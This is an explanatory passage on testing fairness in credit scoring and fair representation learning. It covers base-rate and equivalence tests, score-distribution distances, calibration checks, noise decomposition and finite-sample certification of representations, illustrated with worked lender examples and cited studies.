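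Newer results suggest that a small addition to a pre-trained model can remove some of its unfairness. Shkabrii and colleagues left three pre-trained image models unchanged, two of them versions of CLIP, and trained a small extra layer and a Fair Space for detecting high cheekbones in CelebA. They then reused the Fair Space to predict whether someone is young, a task it was not trained for. The parity gap between men and women was 9 to 12 points, compared with 21 to 24 without the method, and the classifiers kept at least 95% of their average precision.

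## How can one check the condition on a data set?

A lender can check whether η(X) ⊥ A before it trains a fair representation. It estimates η(X) from past applicants whose outcomes and groups it knows, and compares the estimates between the groups.

The lender should split these applicants at random into two parts, fit a model to predict repayment using one part, and compare the model's scores between the two groups in the other. If the lender used the same people for both steps, a flexible model could memorise who repaid, and its scores would be close to Y. With equal base rates, such scores have nearly the same distribution in both groups, regardless of what information the file contains.

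Take the credit check example, where the file is (M, A), and M is always right in group 0 but wrong 30% of the time in group 1. Suppose the model has learnt the correct scores, and the second part of the data has 1,000 people from each group, in exactly the expected proportions:

| Comparison | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference | Needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 4.4 points |
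| Mean score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Distribution of scores | Half 1, half 0 | Half 0.7, half 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.061 |

The last row uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, explained below. It is the only comparison that reveals the problem.

### Base rates

If the data set includes the group, unequal base rates rule out a fair and sufficient representation. If it omits the group, unequal base rates don't show whether one exists, as the example of the dismissed workers showed. Equal base rates don't show this in either case. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. About 10.3% of Hispanic patients and 10.9% of Black patients died, but the model's error rates for the two groups were very different.

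A non-significant test also doesn't prove that base rates are equal. With 1,000 people per group, a sample with identical repayment rates is compatible with true rates of 48% and 52%. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that a significance test can miss a serious gap in a small sample and will flag a trivial gap in a very large one. They recommend equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation. The auditor chooses a tolerance in advance and tries to show that the true difference is smaller. The verdict is "pass", "fail" or "insufficient information".

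At the 5% level, the lender's data pass the test if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in base rates lies entirely within the tolerance. Here the interval runs from −3.7 to +3.7 points, so the data pass with a tolerance of 5 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, the sample is too small to show that the base rates are close enough. The lender would need about 3,400 people per group to pass, even if the rates in the sample stayed exactly equal.

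### Mean scores

If the file omits the group, the condition fails when the groups have equal base rates but unequal mean scores, as with the credit bureau's record. If the file includes the group, the correct score averages to the base rate in each group, so a mismatch suggests that the model is badly fitted.

Huang and Hooker show that the usual regression formula for this comparison's margin of error is invalid when the numbers being tested come from a fixed algorithm, because the algorithm's outputs lack the random error that the formula assumes. The formula still works in the credit check example because the groups are the same size. With 200 people from group 0 and 1,800 from group 1, it would give a standard error of 0.018 instead of the correct 0.036.

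Such errors can change the verdict. Huang and Hooker tested whether rating factors acted as stand-ins for race in the premiums of 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula flagged none of them. The corrected formula found a significant effect at all 34, and at 16 the effect was also large enough to exceed the threshold for concern. (The data covered postal areas, not individual drivers, so the study illustrates the method and doesn't settle the case against any insurer.)

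### The whole distribution of scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two groups' scores is

KS = max over t of |P(score ≥ t | A = 1) − P(score ≥ t | A = 0)|.

For each t, the quantity inside the bars is the parity gap of a lender who approves everyone with a score of at least t, so the distance is the largest parity gap that any single cut-off can produce. In the example, the distance is 0.5, reached for instance at a cut-off of 0.8.

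If the two distributions were identical, the distance in a large sample would exceed

1.358 · √((n₀ + n₁) / (n₀ · n₁))

only 5% of the time, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. For two groups of 1,000 this is 0.061. For groups of 1,900 and 100, it rises to 0.139, so a small group can hide a considerable difference even when the total sample is the same.

Scores are rarely exactly independent of the group in real data, so the lender needs a tolerance here too. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is convenient because it is measured in the same units as the parity gap. A lender who can accept a gap of 5 percentage points at any cut-off needs a distance below 0.05. With 1,000 people per group, a standard bound puts the true distance within 0.094 of the observed one with 95% confidence. The true distance in the example is therefore at least 0.40, which is clearly too large.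 The lender would need at least 3,500 people per group to show with this bound that a distance is below 0.05.

In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) build a tolerance of this kind into training. They measure the distance between each group and the whole population, which gives smaller numbers. With two groups of equal size, this distance is half the one above, or 0.25 in the example.

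The distance has competitors. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) lists it beside total variation and the Wasserstein distance, and *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proposes the area between the groups' cumulative distribution curves. For the credit check, the measures give very different answers:

| Measure | Value | Parity gap that it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean scores | 0 | Average over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, with opposite gaps cancelling |
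| Area between cumulative curves | 0.3 | Average size over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.5 | Largest for any single cut-off |
| Total variation | 1 | Largest for any rule based on the score |

Total variation is 1 because the groups have no scores in common. Someone who approved only people with scores of exactly 0 or 1 would accept everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1. No ordinary lender would do this, but someone building a representation for users they don't trust has to allow for it.

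### Outcomes among people with the same score

The remaining check is whether people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) uses a suitable kind of test to study race and time until reoffending. The analyst shuffles the race labels many times among people in the same stratum and counts how often the resulting disparity is at least as large as the real one. The test is valid in samples of any size. For a lender, the strata would be narrow bands of scores. If the bands are too wide, the groups may differ in average score within a band, which can look like a difference in repayment at the same score.

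This check can reveal that a model is underfitted. Suppose the lender in the credit check example uses a logistic regression that gives M and A separate effects but has no term for their combination. The model can't represent a credit check that is more reliable in one group. It gives everyone with M = 1 a score of 0.85 and everyone else 0.15, so both groups have the same score distribution even though their true repayment probabilities are distributed differently. But among people with a score of 0.85, everyone in group 0 repays and only 70% of group 1 do.

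Underfitting can also create a false difference. Suppose the true scores are 0.9 and 0.1 in both groups, but the training data contain few people from group 1. A model designed to limit overfitting may pull that group's scores towards the average, to 0.7 and 0.3. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is then 0.5, although η(X) is independent of A. In the second part of the data, however, 90% of the people in group 1 with a score of 0.7 repay, which shows that the score is too low.

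The check can also fail because the file omits the group. If the file contains only M, 0.85 and 0.15 are the correct scores, and M is fair and sufficient for that file. Repayment still differs between the groups at each score because the file doesn't record whose credit check is reliable.

Passing the check doesn't prove that the score is sufficient, since a score of 0.5 for everyone would pass too. The lender should also see whether a more flexible model predicts better on the second part of the data. In the logistic regression example, adding the missing term would reduce the squared error from 0.1275 to 0.105.

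### Is the difference in the model or in the data?

Chen and colleagues split the difference between two groups' prediction errors into three parts. Bias comes from a model that is too inflexible, variance comes from limited training data, and noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the features. Only new features can reduce noise. When the file includes the group and both groups have base rate p, the noise in squared error for group a is

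p(1 − p) − Var(η(X) | A = a).

The group with less variable scores therefore has more noise, like group 1 in the credit check example.

To see how much more data would help, Chen and colleagues train a model on samples of increasing size and extrapolate the error in each group. On the Adult census data, the gap between men and women in false-negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimate that even with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 points in false-negative rates and 8 points in false-positive rates would remain.

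Measuring the noise itself is much harder. One method put the unavoidable error for men between 10% and 19%, while another put it at 4% or less. Chen and colleagues note that no estimate of noise is guaranteed to converge to the true value without further assumptions about the data. Any check of η(X) ⊥ A on a long file has the same difficulty, because a better model might always find a pattern that the current one misses.

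### What can a finite sample certify about a representation?

A builder who releases a representation R, and not just a score, needs a limit on the parity gap of every classifier that might use it. An adversary's failure to predict the sensitive attribute from R is weak evidence of such a limit, though many builders rely on it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to recognise the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race (as inferred from dialect and location) from its representations. Sentiment was independent of race in the data. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing, but a new network of the same design, trained on the finished representations, reached 56%. With groups of equal size, this accuracy means that the new network has a parity gap of 12 points.

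Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, ask when a finite sample is enough to certify a representation. Their answer is that this is possible if and only if the chi-squared mutual information between X and R is finite whatever the distribution of the features. This quantity is

I_χ²(X; R) = E[(P(R = r | X = x) / P(R = r) − 1)²],

where the average is over x and r drawn independently. It measures how strongly the file determines the summary. If R contains no random noise and has K possible values, it equals K − 1.

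An auditor can't learn about values of R that never appear in the sample. Suppose R has 100,000 equally common values, and everyone with a given value belongs to the same group, chosen by a coin toss. R then determines everyone's group, but an auditor who samples 2,000 people sees at most 2% of the values and learns nothing about the rest. If R copies a continuous variable, such as exact income, no value recurs and the chi-squared information is infinite.

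The theorem concerns the worst possible data, so a particular data set may be easier to audit. The preprint version proves the "only if" half only for representations without random noise, and its error bounds hold on average over samples, not for each sample. Finite information doesn't guarantee a useful answer. For example, with ten possible values and 1,000 people per group, the bound on the average error is 0.38.

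Gitiaux and Rangwala propose adding normally distributed noise to R, which makes the information finite whenever R is bounded. The amount of noise matters a great deal. If the longest vector R can produce is three times the noise's standard deviation, their bound requires about 13 million people per group to bring the error down to 0.1. Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On two artificial data sets, the parity gaps estimated with adversaries were 0.02 to 0.06 for representations without the noise, but the gaps measured with new classifiers were 0.39 to 0.80. With the noise, the gaps were 0.08 and 0.14 with adversaries, and 0.13 and 0.20 with new classifiers.

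Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid the problem by allowing R to take only a limited number of values. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same summary. The auditor calculates a confidence interval for the share of each group in every cell, then combines these intervals into a limit on the parity gap that holds with 95% confidence for any classifier. In one example using health records, with age as the sensitive attribute, the first classifier had a gap of 26.2 points and the certified limit was 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same summaries, half of them designed to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the limit. The summaries lose some information, since people in the same cell may have different chances of repaying.

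*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* allows R to be continuous and reserves part of the data for a single final test. If R fails, the method returns no representation, because repeated attempts on the same data would eventually pass by luck. The precaution seems justified, because at least four of the six earlier methods in the paper's comparison met the parity limit on validation data and then often broke it on test data. However, the guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, and in practice the adversary is a trained network, which has the weakness that Elazar and Goldberg found.

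A certificate also applies only to the version of the model the auditor examined. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies audits that must remain valid when the owner later changes the model. Such an audit can require more data than learning the model did. In the paper's bound for a finite set of possible models, halving the margin of error quadruples the sample size.

### What to do with the results

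| Result of the checks | Likely explanation | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Score distributions agree within the tolerance, and so do repayment rates at each score | η(X) is nearly independent of A | Use the score as the representation |
| Score distributions agree, but repayment rates differ at the same score | The model is too simple, or the file omits something related to the group | Try a more flexible model, then look for the missing information |
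| Base rates agree, but mean scores differ | An entry mixes outcome and group, or the model fits badly | Refit the model, then collect the missing records or accept a loss |
| Base rates and mean scores agree, but the spreads differ | The file is less informative about one group | Collect better measurements for that group or accept a loss |
| Base rates and score distributions both differ | The outcome itself may depend on the group | Check the outcome records, then accept a loss |
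| The margin of error is wider than the tolerance | The sample is too small to tell | Collect data on more people |

A lender who accepts a loss should measure it at the cut-off it will actually use. The estimate needs its own margin of error because, as Zhao and colleagues state, their limits describe whole populations and leave out the effects of finite samples.

If the spreads differ, the group that needs better measurements is usually the one whose scores lie closer to the average. Adding more applicants of the same kind won't help, because the scores in group 1 would still be 0.7 and 0.3 with a million people. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for the subgroups with the largest gap in errors. Among executives and managers in the Adult data, their model missed 41% of the women with high incomes and 16% of the men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. They suspect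 that the available features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories could narrow the gap.
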